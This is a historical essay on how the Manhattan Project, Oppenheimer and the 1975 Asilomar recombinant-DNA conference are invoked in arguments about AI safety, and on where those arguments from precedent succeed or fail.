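# The Manhattan Project and Asilomar as Precedents in Arguments about AI Safety

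## The two episodes and the arguments built on them

People who argue about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) often draw on two historical episodes. One is the Manhattan Project, the secret US-led wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. The other is a February 1975 meeting at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast, where biologists drew up safety rules for a new kind of genetic experiment. In *We've Been Here Before*, the historians Marc Aidinoff and David Kaiser criticize commentators and policymakers for too often focusing on a single episode, most commonly one of these two, when they face a new technology.

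People cite the Manhattan Project and Asilomar in arguments about AI safety because in both cases scientists recognised a danger in their own field before the public had heard of it, and some of them tried to act. But the physicists built the weapon, while the biologists stopped some of their experiments and asked how to resume them safely.

### The Manhattan Project, 1938 to 1945

The bombing of Hiroshima came less than seven years after the discovery of nuclear fission. In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, working in Berlin, bombarded uranium with neutrons and found much lighter elements among the products. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus had split in two and released energy. A splitting nucleus also releases more neutrons, which can split further nuclei, and physicists soon saw that such a chain reaction, left unchecked, could cause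 an enormous explosion. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, drafted by the émigré physicists Leo Szilard and Eugene Wigner, that warned President Franklin Roosevelt of this possibility and of German work on uranium.

Roosevelt's government responded cautiously. It spent about $15 million on fission research between 1939 and 1941, according to *The Manhattan Project*, an encyclopedia article by Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear weapons. In 1944 the Army was spending that much every six days. British scientists did much to bring about the change by persuading their American colleagues in 1941 that a bomb was feasible. In 1942 Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research, recommended an all-out effort, and Roosevelt approved it, apparently without consulting anyone else. The Army Corps of Engineers took charge through a new unit, the Manhattan Engineer District, under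 Brigadier General Leslie Groves.

Most of the work went into making fuel. Over 99 percent of natural uranium is uranium-238, which cannot sustain the chain reaction that a bomb needs. The builders needed either the rare uranium-235, which is chemically identical and very hard to separate, or plutonium, a new element that forms when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons in a reactor. Fehner and Gosling (2012) explain in *The Manhattan Project*, a history for the US Department of Energy, that Groves pursued both routes because nobody knew which would succeed. The separation plants were at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, and the reactors were at Hanford in Washington State. The laboratory at Los Alamos in New Mexico, under the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, designed the bombs.

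The Manhattan Project was a huge industrial undertaking, and the physicists most people associate with it were a small part of it. In *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, Wellerstein (2013) uses the project's own personnel statistics to estimate that roughly half a million people had worked on the bomb by August 1945, or one American in 250. The usual figure of about 125,000 covers only the workforce at its peak in June 1944, and he found that construction workers at the two big sites left at a rate of 17 to 20 percent a month. Los Alamos had a couple of thousand people at most. The project cost about $2 billion, 63 percent of it for Oak Ridge. The total was a little under 1 percent of what the United States spent on the war.

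To keep the Manhattan Project secret, the FBI and military intelligence ran background checks on researchers, and Groves imposed compartmentalisation, which limited how much any one person could learn about the project as a whole. On 16 July 1945 the project tested a plutonium device in the New Mexico desert. The United States dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August and a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki on 9 August, and Japan surrendered on 14 August.

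The choice of starting date can affect how justified the project seems. Wellerstein reserves the name "Manhattan Project" for the production programme that began in late 1942. He observes that officials sometimes preferred to stress its continuity with the earlier research, because fear of the Nazis justified that research more easily than the later stages. German Army Ordnance had considered a major bomb effort in early 1942 and decided against it because the weapon looked feasible but too expensive, too risky and too slow to matter in a war that Germany expected to win soon. People who cite the project as proof that a race forces a country to act are describing the Americans' sincere belief that they were in one.

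### Recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA is DNA made by joining pieces from different organisms. Researchers use enzymes to cut a DNA molecule at a precise place and insert a foreign piece. A bacterium that takes up the result copies it each time it divides. The biochemist Paul Berg and his laboratory at Stanford University made the first such molecules in the early 1970s. They then planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus known to cause cancer in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a younger virologist, telephoned Berg to object, and Berg called the experiment off in December 1971 (Science History Institute, *Science, Interrupted*, 2025). Concern spread after Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer published a much simpler technique in 1973. In July 1974 Berg and a group of colleagues published a letter asking biologists for a voluntary moratorium on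 certain experiments. The 1975 Asilomar conference worked out terms on which research could resume. In June 1976 the US government issued guidelines, based extensively on the conference's recommendations, for researchers funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH).

Making bomb fuel required vast plants that only a government could build, while recombinant DNA work needed only a laboratory bench, often in the middle of a city. Janet Mertz, one of Berg's graduate students, cut the enzymes needed for the procedure from six to two. By her account, this turned a task that perhaps only Stanford could manage into a possible science project for "a bright high school student". The difference matters for any comparison with AI because it determines who could break a rule without anyone noticing.

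### Early comparisons with AI

Both comparisons predate the surge of public interest in AI in 2023. At European conferences on computing and philosophy in 2009 and 2010, researchers compared scenarios of an AI arms race with the Cold War. By 2015 Katja Grace, an AI risk researcher, had made case studies of both episodes for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation concerned with the dangers of highly capable AI.

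Grace's 67-page report on the 1975 conference draws on interviews with Berg and David Baltimore, another organiser. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), it was meant to find out whether the familiar story of scientists who foresaw a danger and headed it off "is true", and what it might teach about AI. The companion study dealt with Szilard, who patented the nuclear chain reaction in 1934, years before anyone discovered fission, and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. AI Impacts, a project that collects evidence on the future of AI, lists that patent among past efforts to address a novel danger that people expected to arrive abruptly.

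Campaigners also invoked the bomb. In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter against autonomous weapons. The letter compared them with nuclear weapons, partly for contrast, since nuclear weapons need costly, scarce materials, whereas killer robots would become cheap and ubiquitous. Amnon Eden (2016) quoted the letter alongside the story of Asilomar in *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for policymakers from a London think tank. Eden wanted to show that worrying about AI was respectable and that calling for precautions was normal, since people had also taken precautions against the dangers of atomic energy and genetic engineering.

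The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* (2021) also uses both histories, to examine when private actors restrain themselves with little help from the state. Its six cases include the 1975 Asilomar conference and a 1939 effort by Szilard and other physicists to keep fission results out of print. Self-governance seemed more likely where the risks were salient, the field was small, the government looked ready to step in, and journals and scientists with strong credentials supported it.

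### How an argument from precedent can fail

All of these are arguments from precedent. Each has three parts: an account of a past event, a claim that the present situation resembles it, and a lesson for the present drawn from that resemblance. In a blunt example, the account is that biologists restrained themselves in the 1970s and no disaster followed, the claimed resemblance is that AI developers are in the same position, and the lesson is that society can leave AI developers to restrain themselves.

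Asilomar may have differed from the accounts used in these arguments. The moratorium was a stopgap, and scientists did not have the final say on what replaced it. Eden makes the restraint sound lasting and sufficient, writing that the biologists' measures "proved effective" and that the moratorium "has been universally observed". In Cambridge, Massachusetts, the home of Harvard and MIT, a citizens' board held public meetings through the autumn of 1976, then demanded site inspections and a local biohazards committee, beyond what the federal guidelines required. The absence of a disaster is also weak evidence that the measures worked. The Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies* acknowledges that many of the feared hazards later turned out to be exaggerated. If the experiments were mostly harmless, nothing terrible would have happened without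 the rules either.

The likeness may also be weak. Most of the biologists worked in public institutions, while most AI scientists work for companies. Berg himself drew this distinction, according to Quartz's *What AI mavens can learn from a 1975 genetics conference*, and the Harvard International Review concedes it while recommending the precedent. Eden reports Grace's finding that the biologists faced overwhelmingly immediate risks, whereas Eden put human-level AI at least fifteen years away. Such a gap can close as a technology advances, so a comparison that was poor in 2016 may be better a decade later, and a good one may become worse. According to RAND, an American policy research institute, an international structure like the one for nuclear technology may suit AI if AI poses serious risks of broad harm, takes substantial resources to acquire and depends on physical assets that inspectors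 can monitor, but the nuclear model is much less useful if AI doesn't meet those conditions.

Finally, even if the history is accurate and the comparison is sound, the lesson may not follow. One success shows that self-restraint is possible but not that it is dependable, and the Center on Long-Term Risk describes historical cases of it as rare. *Trust in Science*, a 2017 paper on the proposed ban on editing heritable human genes, raises the same difficulty for biologists who cited Asilomar as their model, questioning what exactly carries over from the earlier case and whether it still has the force it supposedly had then. Eden's own lesson, that precautions against a powerful technology are normal, is modest enough to withstand most of these objections, but the blunt version is not.

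### The same history for opposite ends

People who agree on the facts can still draw opposite lessons from them. In *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, an Issues in Science and Technology article condensed from their chapter, Aidinoff and Kaiser point out that the phrase "a Manhattan Project for AI" has two different meanings. Some people mean a large, coordinated push to overcome technical obstacles, while others mean tight control over dangerous information. Advocates of racing invoke the push, and usually the fear of a rival as well. Advocates of restraint cite the scientists who had misgivings, or the arms race that followed. For sceptics, who doubt that AI threatens humanity at all, the bomb is most useful as a contrast. By early 1939 physicists had measured nuclear fission and calculated the energy it released, and a sceptic can ask for equivalent evidence about AI.

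People disagree about the 1975 conference in much the same way. According to Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*, the historian Luis Campos distinguishes three competing memories of it: a model of responsible self-governance, a needless disruption of good science, and an elitist exercise that shut other people out. Advocates of an AI pause generally rely on the first. James Watson, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, championed the second. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* recounts that he supported the moratorium early on, came to regret it, and from 1975 campaigned against any legislation on recombinant DNA. People who want faster AI development can cite his change of mind as a warning against pausing.

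Sceptics also cite the conference. In *Getting democracy wrong*, Gwendolyn Blue and Mél Hogan (2024) contrast the biologists' attention to laboratory safety, a subject the biologists understood, with the "doomsday speculations" at a 2017 AI conference on the same site. Blue and Hogan would rather people dealt with harms that AI already causes, such as surveillance and discrimination.

### Three charges against the comparisons

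Critics bring three main charges, and each calls for a different kind of evidence.

One charge is that the comparisons misremember what happened. J. Benjamin Hurlbut, a historian of science, calls the 1975 Asilomar conference "near-mythic" in *Taking responsibility* (2025). Aidinoff and Kaiser argue that the biologists' self-policing was a small part of a process in which city councils, physicians and residents also had a say. This charge is the easiest to settle because the events are well documented. But an error matters only if the argument depends on it. An argument that gives 125,000 as the Manhattan Project's total workforce is wrong by a factor of four but may still hold, whereas one that claims scientists alone made recombinant DNA safe loses its main premise.

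Critics also charge that the comparisons present scientific self-governance too favorably. Under self-governance, researchers set and apply the limits on their own work with little outside control. The Ford School of Public Policy's *Parthasarathy speaks at AAAS Annual meeting about Asilomar’s legacy* (2025) reports that Shobita Parthasarathy, a scholar of science policy, disputed the usual praise of Asilomar on these grounds at a session on AI. Blue and Hogan object that the model treats technical experts as the people best qualified to govern a technology and leaves the public to receive their conclusions. Some participants in 1975 also openly hoped that rules of their own would keep Congress from passing stricter ones. That motive does not make the rules bad, but an admirer of the conference has to show who enforced them and what would have happened to a laboratory that refused to comply.

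The last charge is that the comparisons hide commercial interests. Berg wrote in 2008 that scientists at public institutions should work out regulation with the public as early as possible, and that once corporate scientists dominate a field "it will simply be too late". Blue and Hogan apply this warning to AI, where they say wealthy people and technology institutions with a financial stake took over a format that publicly funded researchers had invented. This contrast is slightly overstated, since Cohen and Boyer's technique led to the first biotechnology patent, and Doogab Yi (2025) finds in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* that safety and commerce were already in tension in the 1970s. Regulation could also help business, as Robin Wolfe Scheffler (2025) argues in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, where local rules around Boston enabled the biotechnology industry to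 operate there. A financial interest also does not refute an argument, so when the head of a frontier lab, a company that builds the most capable AI models, invokes Oppenheimer or Asilomar, the critic still has to show what the comparison leaves out and how the company gains from the omission.

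## The "Oppenheimer moment"

People speak of an "Oppenheimer moment" when they think the makers of a dangerous technology have to face responsibility for it. The phrase became common in the AI debate in July 2023, when Christopher Nolan's film *Oppenheimer* came out. On a panel after a screening that month, Nolan said that leading AI researchers "literally refer to this right now as their 'Oppenheimer Moment'". According to Syfy Wire, which attended, he said they were looking to the physicist's story to learn what responsibilities scientists have when a new technology may have unintended consequences. Hollywood's writers and actors were then on strike, partly over AI, and in Rolling Stone UK's *Christopher Nolan warns that AI is reaching an ‘Oppenheimer moment’*, Nolan says that people who innovate with technology, in film-making as in science, "have to maintain accountability".

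### Oppenheimer among AI researchers

Nolan was passing on private conversations, but some public evidence supports what he said. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, had paraphrased Oppenheimer for years. *The Doomsday Invention*, a New Yorker article (Khatchadourian, 2015), reports that the philosopher Nick Bostrom once asked Hinton why he did AI research if he expected political systems to use it to terrorise people. Hinton replied that he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". He was echoing Oppenheimer's remark that people who see something "technically sweet" go ahead and do it. By May 2023 Hinton had left Google and was warning about AI. A New York Times article from that month, reprinted in The San Juan Daily Star, says that he used to paraphrase Oppenheimer when people asked how he could work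 on something potentially dangerous, and that he no longer does.

Some AI researchers were also reading *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*, Richard Rhodes's long 1986 history. The evidence is anecdotal. In Marketplace's *What our nuclear history can teach us about AI* (2023), the Vox journalist Dylan Matthews describes visiting the offices of Anthropic, a frontier lab, and seeing the book on a coffee table and an Oppenheimer sticker on an employee's laptop. The Atlantic interviewed Rhodes about the book's new popularity. Readers could draw different lessons from it. In the opening pages Rhodes quotes Oppenheimer saying that the deep things in science "are found because it was possible to find them", which can serve as an excuse for going ahead. Matthews drew a lesson about openness from the history. The physicist Niels Bohr begged Roosevelt and Churchill to tell Stalin about the bomb, because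 he thought secrecy would lead to an arms race. Matthews suggests that countries could similarly share information about who is buying AI processors and who is training which models.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, also invited the comparison. He told the New York Times that he and Oppenheimer share a birthday, and he described the Manhattan Project as having "the level of ambition we aspire to". OpenAI employed several hundred people at the time, while about half a million had worked on the bomb. After seeing the film, Altman posted that he had hoped it would inspire a generation of children to become physicists, but that it "really missed the mark on that". Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI researcher, posted that he had hoped for a true story about the "Avengers of Science". Vice's *The People Building AI with ‘Existential Risk’ Are Really Not Getting ‘Oppenheimer’* treats both posts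 as signs that people who compared their own work to the bomb had missed the point of a film about its horrors. That reading may be a little harsh on two short posts, but the posts do show that AI developers could admire Oppenheimer as a builder without dwelling on his doubts.

### Building AI weapons and banning them

Alexander Karp runs Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armies and intelligence agencies. Four days after the film opened, he argued in a New York Times essay, *Our Oppenheimer Moment* (Karp, 2023), that the United States should press ahead with AI weapons. He granted that fears about AI were "not unjustified" and wanted barriers to stop AI programs from connecting themselves to power grids, defence networks and air traffic control. But he opposed a halt because he thought America's adversaries would carry on regardless, and he criticised engineers who would write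 advertising software but nothing for the Marines. *Palantir's Alex Karp promotes the A.I. military-industrial complex* (Meyer, 2023) called him the latest of many people to draw the nuclear parallel.

Karp wanted readers to repeat the moment in 1939 when Einstein wrote to Roosevelt urging him to act quickly. Oppenheimer had no part in that letter. Germany never mounted the major effort Einstein feared, so the letter is weak evidence that America's rivals are racing now.

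Karp did disclose his commercial interest. He wrote that Palantir "has a stake in this debate", since the US military and its allies use its software for selecting targets. He also wrote that the company's interests and the country's were "fundamentally aligned", which a critic can dispute. The graph accompanying the essay is harder to defend. As Vice points out, it set 50,000 kilotons of explosive power beside 10 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside an AI model. A parameter count measures only a model's size, not how destructive it is.

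Diplomats used the same phrase to argue for restricting such weapons. In April 2024, 144 states attended a conference in Vienna, hosted by Austria, on autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without a human decision. Stop Killer Robots' *Vienna conference affirms commitment to new international law* quotes the Austrian foreign minister, Alexander Schallenberg, calling this "the 'Oppenheimer moment' of our generation" and urging states to agree on rules that would keep humans in control. The conference's summary repeated the phrase, according to Dawn's *Vienna conference urges regulation of AI weapons*, and warned that geopolitical tensions could lead a scientific breakthrough "down a very dangerous path". Schallenberg shared Karp's worry about rivalry between states, but took it as the reason to regulate the weapons, whereas Karp had taken it as the reason to build them.

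Senator Edward Markey also called for laws, in Scientific American's *Oppenheimer Offers Us a Fresh Warning of AI's Danger*. He argued that the United States had ignored Oppenheimer's advice to control nuclear technology internationally, had started an arms race instead, and should not repeat the mistake with AI. He wanted Congress to begin with his own bills, including one to prevent AI from launching nuclear weapons.

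### The phrase in 2026

Nolan's remark was still being quoted three years after the film. The technology site TechRadar ran it in July 2026 in *Quote of the day by The Odyssey director Chris Nolan* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026). By then, other writers had used the phrase "Oppenheimer moment" to discuss whether a private company should control a technology that its own leaders compare to the bomb.

*AI's Oppenheimer Moment* (Torenberg, 2026) took up this question in March, during a dispute between Anthropic and the US government over military use of Anthropic's models. Torenberg, who works at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, asks the reader to imagine that a private company headed by Oppenheimer had built the bomb in 1945. Oppenheimer offers President Truman a demonstration over an uninhabited area but won't permit an attack on Japanese cities, and the bomb he supplies disarms itself over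 population centres. Torenberg grants that it isn't obvious how Truman should respond, but says anyone who objects to government control of military AI must explain why someone else deserves that power.

The question is fair, but the real Oppenheimer never tried to withhold the bomb and advised the government to use it. Torenberg also assumes that the decision to build has already been made. Many people who speak of an Oppenheimer moment for AI would disagree, because the more powerful systems they fear do not exist yet.

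The comparison came up again in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". A few days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development (*Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*, The Times of Israel). In *Oppenheimer, Inc*, the business commentator Galloway (2026) asked whether Americans in 1946 would have let Oppenheimer raise venture capital and sell nuclear weapons to the United Arab Emirates and Procter & Gamble. He called it "obnoxious and unhelpful" for AI founders to discover the danger after becoming billionaires. He still wanted regulation, but objected to who was giving the warning and when.

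Gibbons (2026) makes a more useful comparison in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, published later that month. Gibbons thinks nuclear analogies mislead AI policy in several ways but are accurate about the danger of giving one person enormous responsibility. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of a frontier lab can decide to release a model that might eventually harm millions of people. This comparison puts the executive in Truman's place. Oppenheimer could advise on the use of the bomb but could not order or forbid it. An AI executive who claims to be in Oppenheimer's position therefore understates their own power, at least over the decision to release.

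### What Oppenheimer did from 1945 to 1954

By June 1945 Germany had surrendered. The Interim Committee, which advised Secretary of War Henry Stimson on atomic policy, had already recommended dropping the bomb without warning on a Japanese war plant surrounded by workers' homes. The committee's scientific panel, made up of the physicists Oppenheimer, Arthur Compton, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence, considered whether a harmless demonstration might end the war instead, as some of their colleagues in Chicago had urged in the Franck Report. On 16 June the panel answered that it could "propose no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war" and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". It recommended telling Britain, the Soviet Union, France and China about the weapon before it was used. It added that scientists had no special competence in the political and military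 problems the bomb raised.

Different advice might not have changed much. Wellerstein, whose recent book on Truman and the control of nuclear weapons is described in AIP's *Q&A* (2026), has argued that Truman never chose between bombing Japan and invading it. The planners expected to do both, and Truman mostly let their plans go forward. If he is right, it is hard to find one moment when a scientist's refusal would have stopped the bombing. The options had narrowed over three years of building the bomb, and by the time anyone asked the panel about a demonstration, most of the people with authority had long assumed that the United States would use it.

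Oppenheimer's public reckoning came too late to affect the bombing of Hiroshima or Nagasaki. On 17 August he and the panel wrote to Stimson that the nation's safety could rest "only on making future wars impossible". In October he told Truman that he felt he had blood on his hands, and Truman afterwards called him a crybaby. In a 1947 lecture he said that the physicists "have known sin". People usually have these scenes in mind when they speak of an Oppenheimer moment. But he did not disown the work, and on a visit to Japan in 1960 he told reporters that he didn't regret his part in the bomb's technical success.

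Oppenheimer felt regret, but he also helped to write a plan. In early 1946 he was the leading scientific member of a board of consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal, that advised the State Department on atomic energy. The board doubted that inspectors could police national programmes that were free to mine uranium and make bomb fuel. It proposed instead that an international authority should own or run the dangerous activities, so that the others would be warned if a country was caught doing them alone. Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations that June, adding penalties that no country could veto, and the Soviet Union rejected it. Markey's claim that officials ignored Oppenheimer is therefore too simple. They adopted much of his plan but changed it in ways he disliked, and the Soviet Union, which already had a bomb programme, might well have refused the original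 too.

The dispute over the hydrogen bomb began after the first Soviet atomic test, in August 1949. A hydrogen bomb uses a fission explosion to set off nuclear fusion, and it can be hundreds of times more powerful than the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima. Oppenheimer chaired the General Advisory Committee of the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that had taken over the nuclear programme. In October 1949 all eight members present opposed a crash effort to build the new weapon, and six of them, including Oppenheimer, wrote that "a super bomb should never be produced". The same report recommended making more fission weapons. Truman overruled the committee on 31 January 1950.

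The committee gave this advice in secret, and Truman directed it not to discuss its reasons. Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, published criticism of the hydrogen bomb programme in 1950, but Oppenheimer kept silent. Bethe recalled in *Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* that Oppenheimer obeyed the directive very strictly and, after the president's decision, "would never discuss any matters of policy with me".

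In December 1953 the Atomic Energy Commission suspended Oppenheimer's security clearance. The charges concerned his past associations with Communists and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. The commission revoked the clearance after a four-week closed hearing in April and May 1954, according to Breaking Energy. The commissioners based their decision on his character and associations, not on his advice. In 2022 the US energy secretary voided the decision as the product of a flawed process. Linder (2020), in *The Security Hearing of J. Robert Oppenheimer (1954)*, calls him the most prominent victim of the McCarthy era. Karp's essay mentions the revocation but omits that the charges against Oppenheimer included his advice against building the hydrogen bomb.

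Oppenheimer had no single moment of reckoning. In 1945 he supported using the bomb and voiced his misgivings later. In 1949 he objected to developing the hydrogen bomb before anyone had a workable design. People who want AI developers to speak up early would do better to cite 1949, although it is a less encouraging precedent, because the government's most senior scientific advisers on nuclear weapons agreed with one another and spoke before the decision, and the president still overruled them within about three months.

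### What was "technically sweet"

The remark that Hinton paraphrased and Karp quoted comes from the 1954 hearing, where Oppenheimer was talking about the hydrogen bomb. *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (Polenberg, 2002), an edited version of the transcript, places it on 13 April, the second day. Oppenheimer was discussing how his committee would have responded in 1949 if it had known what physicists learned later. Though reluctant to speculate, he judged that people go ahead with a project if it looks "technically sweet", and argue about its use only once it has succeeded. He said this had happened with the atomic bomb, which he thought nobody had opposed making. He added that he couldn't imagine the committee's report would have had the same tone if its members had known in late 1949 what they knew by early 1951.

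In between, in early 1951, Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam had found a hydrogen bomb design that would work. Three days after his first remark, Oppenheimer used the word "sweet" again and made his meaning clear. He said the 1949 programme had been "a tortured thing", while the 1951 programme was "technically so sweet that you could not argue about that". The remaining problem was the military, political and humane one of what to do with the weapon.

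Karp's quotation is accurate, since Oppenheimer did extend the remark to the atomic bomb. But Karp offers it as evidence of a "bias toward action and inquiry" and leaves out the hydrogen bomb, which makes the remark look like a rule that Oppenheimer lived by. Oppenheimer was explaining why he had stopped resisting the hydrogen bomb, which he had once said nobody should ever build. He was also defending himself before a board that suspected him of obstructing it, so he had good reason to stress the technical doubts of 1949. Those doubts can't have been the only reason for resisting the weapon, because his committee's report had given a determined effort a better than even chance of success within five years, and the majority objected largely on moral grounds.

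Bethe described a similar change of mind. He told the hearing that he began working on the hydrogen bomb in 1950 mainly in the hope of proving it impossible, which he thought would be the best security for the United States. After the 1951 design made the weapon look very likely to work, he felt that "we should have that first and as soon as possible". Bethe spoke of the fear that someone else would build it, whereas Oppenheimer spoke of the appeal of a beautiful idea, but for both men the case against the weapon weakened once it looked feasible. This gives AI researchers a more specific warning than the general one about curiosity, which is that anyone who opposes building a dangerous system partly because it probably won't work should decide in advance what to say if it does.

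### Objections to the phrase

In the summer of 2023 Hodan Omaar, an analyst at the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, argued in *No, We Aren't in an Oppenheimer Moment for AI* that the phrase overstates the danger of AI. Omaar agreed with Karp that the United States shouldn't stop developing AI, but rejected the comparison he had used to support that conclusion. Omaar argued that an atomic bomb is catastrophic if someone detonates it and "the world remains the same" if nobody does, whereas AI has many uses. A model that might suggest ways to make a chemical weapon, for example, can also help to design drugs. Omaar worried that policymakers with the bomb in mind would think only about risk and neglect to spread the benefits.

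Omaar is right that AI is the more varied technology. Matthews agrees, comparing it to electricity, and adds that its usefulness will make it harder to regulate. But Omaar's account of the bomb is wrong. Nuclear weapons have shaped world politics since 1945 without anyone using them in war again, and Karp's essay quotes the economist Thomas Schelling on this point: "The power to hurt is bargaining power." Nuclear weapons can also do harm without exploding. Markey notes that uranium mining caused cancer among members of the Navajo Nation.

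Omaar also wrote that AI systems could still do very little and that talk of existential risk was "entirely speculative". The first claim is out of date, because AI became far more capable over the next three years. The second is still disputed. In autumn 2026 the science writer Philip Ball rejected the idea that AI could destroy humanity, calling it a story that the AI industry had imposed (Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*). Greater capability doesn't prove that extinction is likely, but it does weaken any reassurance based on AI's limited abilities, just as the 1951 design weakened the technical case against the hydrogen bomb.

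Vice complained that the comparison makes AI executives look grand. If investors and generals believe that a chatbot is in the same class as the atomic bomb, the company that sells it benefits. Matthews had heard a version of this from people who said that warnings about AI were a form of marketing, like boasting that one's car is dangerously fast. He found this far-fetched, because Amodei and others had written about the dangers of AI for years before they had companies to promote. His reply answers the charge of insincerity fairly well but not Vice's complaint, since an executive can be sincere and still profit from the comparison.

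Defenders of the phrase can reply that it is a call for AI developers to act before they release something dangerous, while they still have a choice. That is close to the question Nolan attributed to the researchers, and Common Dreams' *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* (2026) similarly argues that scientists' considerable influence gives them a profound responsibility. Matthews noticed that the atomic scientists' doubts mostly followed the bombing, whereas AI developers are worrying while they build, which helps this reply. But their worry is useful in practice only if it changes what they build or release, and the phrase gives little guidance on that. Karp and Schallenberg could both adopt it because it specifies no action or deadline.

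The remaining objection is that the phrase reduces the history of the bomb to the story of one remorseful man. It leaves out nearly everyone else who worked on the project and the officials who decided how to use the bomb. Oppenheimer is also an odd model for anyone who wants scientists to object in time. In the summer of 1945, while other scientists on the project were signing the Franck Report and Szilard's petition, he was advising the government that it had no acceptable alternative to using the bomb.

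## The atomic scientists who objected, as models for AI researchers

Y Cooper, a mathematician who studies how neural networks work, asked the director of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton for advice about the social effects of that research. The director suggested looking to Oppenheimer's life, but after reading three biographies, Cooper concluded only that it was a life to avoid. In *This Year's Nobel Prizes Are a Warning about AI*, written for Scientific American at the end of 2024, Cooper recommends two other physicists as models: Lise Meitner, who refused to work on the bomb, and Joseph Rotblat, who left Los Alamos before the bomb was finished. Other writers choose Leo Szilard, who tried to keep the physics secret, or the Chicago scientists who asked the government not to use the bomb on Japan without warning.

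People who cite these scientists as models for AI researchers often imply that insiders can change the outcome of a dangerous project, not just keep their own consciences clear. The historical evidence for this is weaker than the scientists' reputations suggest.

### Szilard's secrecy campaign, 1939 and 1940

In 1935, before nuclear physicists had much to hide, Szilard proposed to the head of physics at Oxford that those in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. He predicted that people would think action premature "until it will be too late to take any action". According to *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976), leading British physicists were unimpressed. They thought his chain reaction unworkable, which it was in the form he then imagined, and they suspected that he had patented it for the money.

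News of fission reached Szilard in New York in January 1939. He asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep fission work quiet, and Fermi replied "Nuts!" Both men thought they were being conservative. To Fermi that meant playing down the chance of a chain reaction, and to Szilard it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions. In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2022) finds the same misunderstanding in discussions of AI. Developers consider it conservative to assume that progress won't be faster than expected, while safety experts consider it conservative to assume that it will.

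Nobody yet knew whether each fission released enough neutrons to sustain a chain reaction. On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose team in Paris was working on the question, that he might cable a request to hold back results. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot-Curie on other business and didn't mention secrecy, and the French heard nothing more for weeks.

By mid-March the Columbia physicists had found that fission does release neutrons, by their estimate about two per fission. German troops had just marched into what remained of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Edward Teller urged Fermi to delay publication. Fermi thought publishing was basic to scientific morality, but he accepted the majority's wish. Then they learned that the French had already published the finding that fission releases neutrons. Fermi thought there was nothing left to protect, but Szilard answered that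 the number of neutrons per fission was still unpublished.

Leo Szilard's friends organised quickly. The physicist Victor Weisskopf telegraphed Paris, proposing that scientists still submit papers to journals, so that nobody lost credit, but that the journals delay printing them. Cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists agreed to help, as did the editor of the main American physics journal and a competing group in Washington. Niels Bohr went along with the plan, although he doubted that anyone could keep the secret.

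Only the French refused to join the pact. Joliot-Curie believed in open science and thought a bomb was many years away. His team also doubted that everyone would stick to an unprecedented agreement promoted, as far as they knew, by two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. If they kept quiet and others published, they might lose the credit, and with it the money to develop nuclear power. A frontier lab would have much the same doubts if a competitor asked it to hold back. Weart suggests that the French might have taken the plan more seriously if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written to them about it.

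On 22 April the French published a neutron count high enough for a chain reaction. A week later German officials held a secret meeting on fission and set up a project in the war office.

Szilard had more success in 1940, when he persuaded Fermi not to publish the finding that graphite could slow neutrons in a reactor. German physicists had measured graphite wrongly and relied instead on heavy water, which came from a single source that the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. In May, Louis Turner sent Szilard a draft paper explaining how to make what we now call plutonium. Szilard saw that this was a much easier route to bomb fuel than separating uranium, and Turner agreed to delay publication.

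### What the secrecy achieved

Katja Grace's 72-page study *Leó Szilárd and the Danger of Nuclear Weapons* (2015) uses primary and secondary sources and two interviews to examine whether Szilard foresaw the danger and reduced it. According to MIRI, its publisher, Grace credits him with several important predictions but finds that his 1934 patent neither kept the technology secret nor interested the military. His later efforts kept many sensitive results out of print and probably slowed the German project "in expectation", that is, given the odds at the time. In practice they may have made little difference, because the German project fell far behind for other reasons.

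Even the success of withholding Fermi's graphite paper is uncertain. Ord points out that Soviet physicists published accurate graphite measurements in a prominent journal and the Germans apparently didn't notice, so they might have missed Fermi's paper too. Secrecy also alerted the Soviets. In 1940 their scientists noticed that the names of well-known physicists had disappeared from the journals and worked out that America must be building a bomb.

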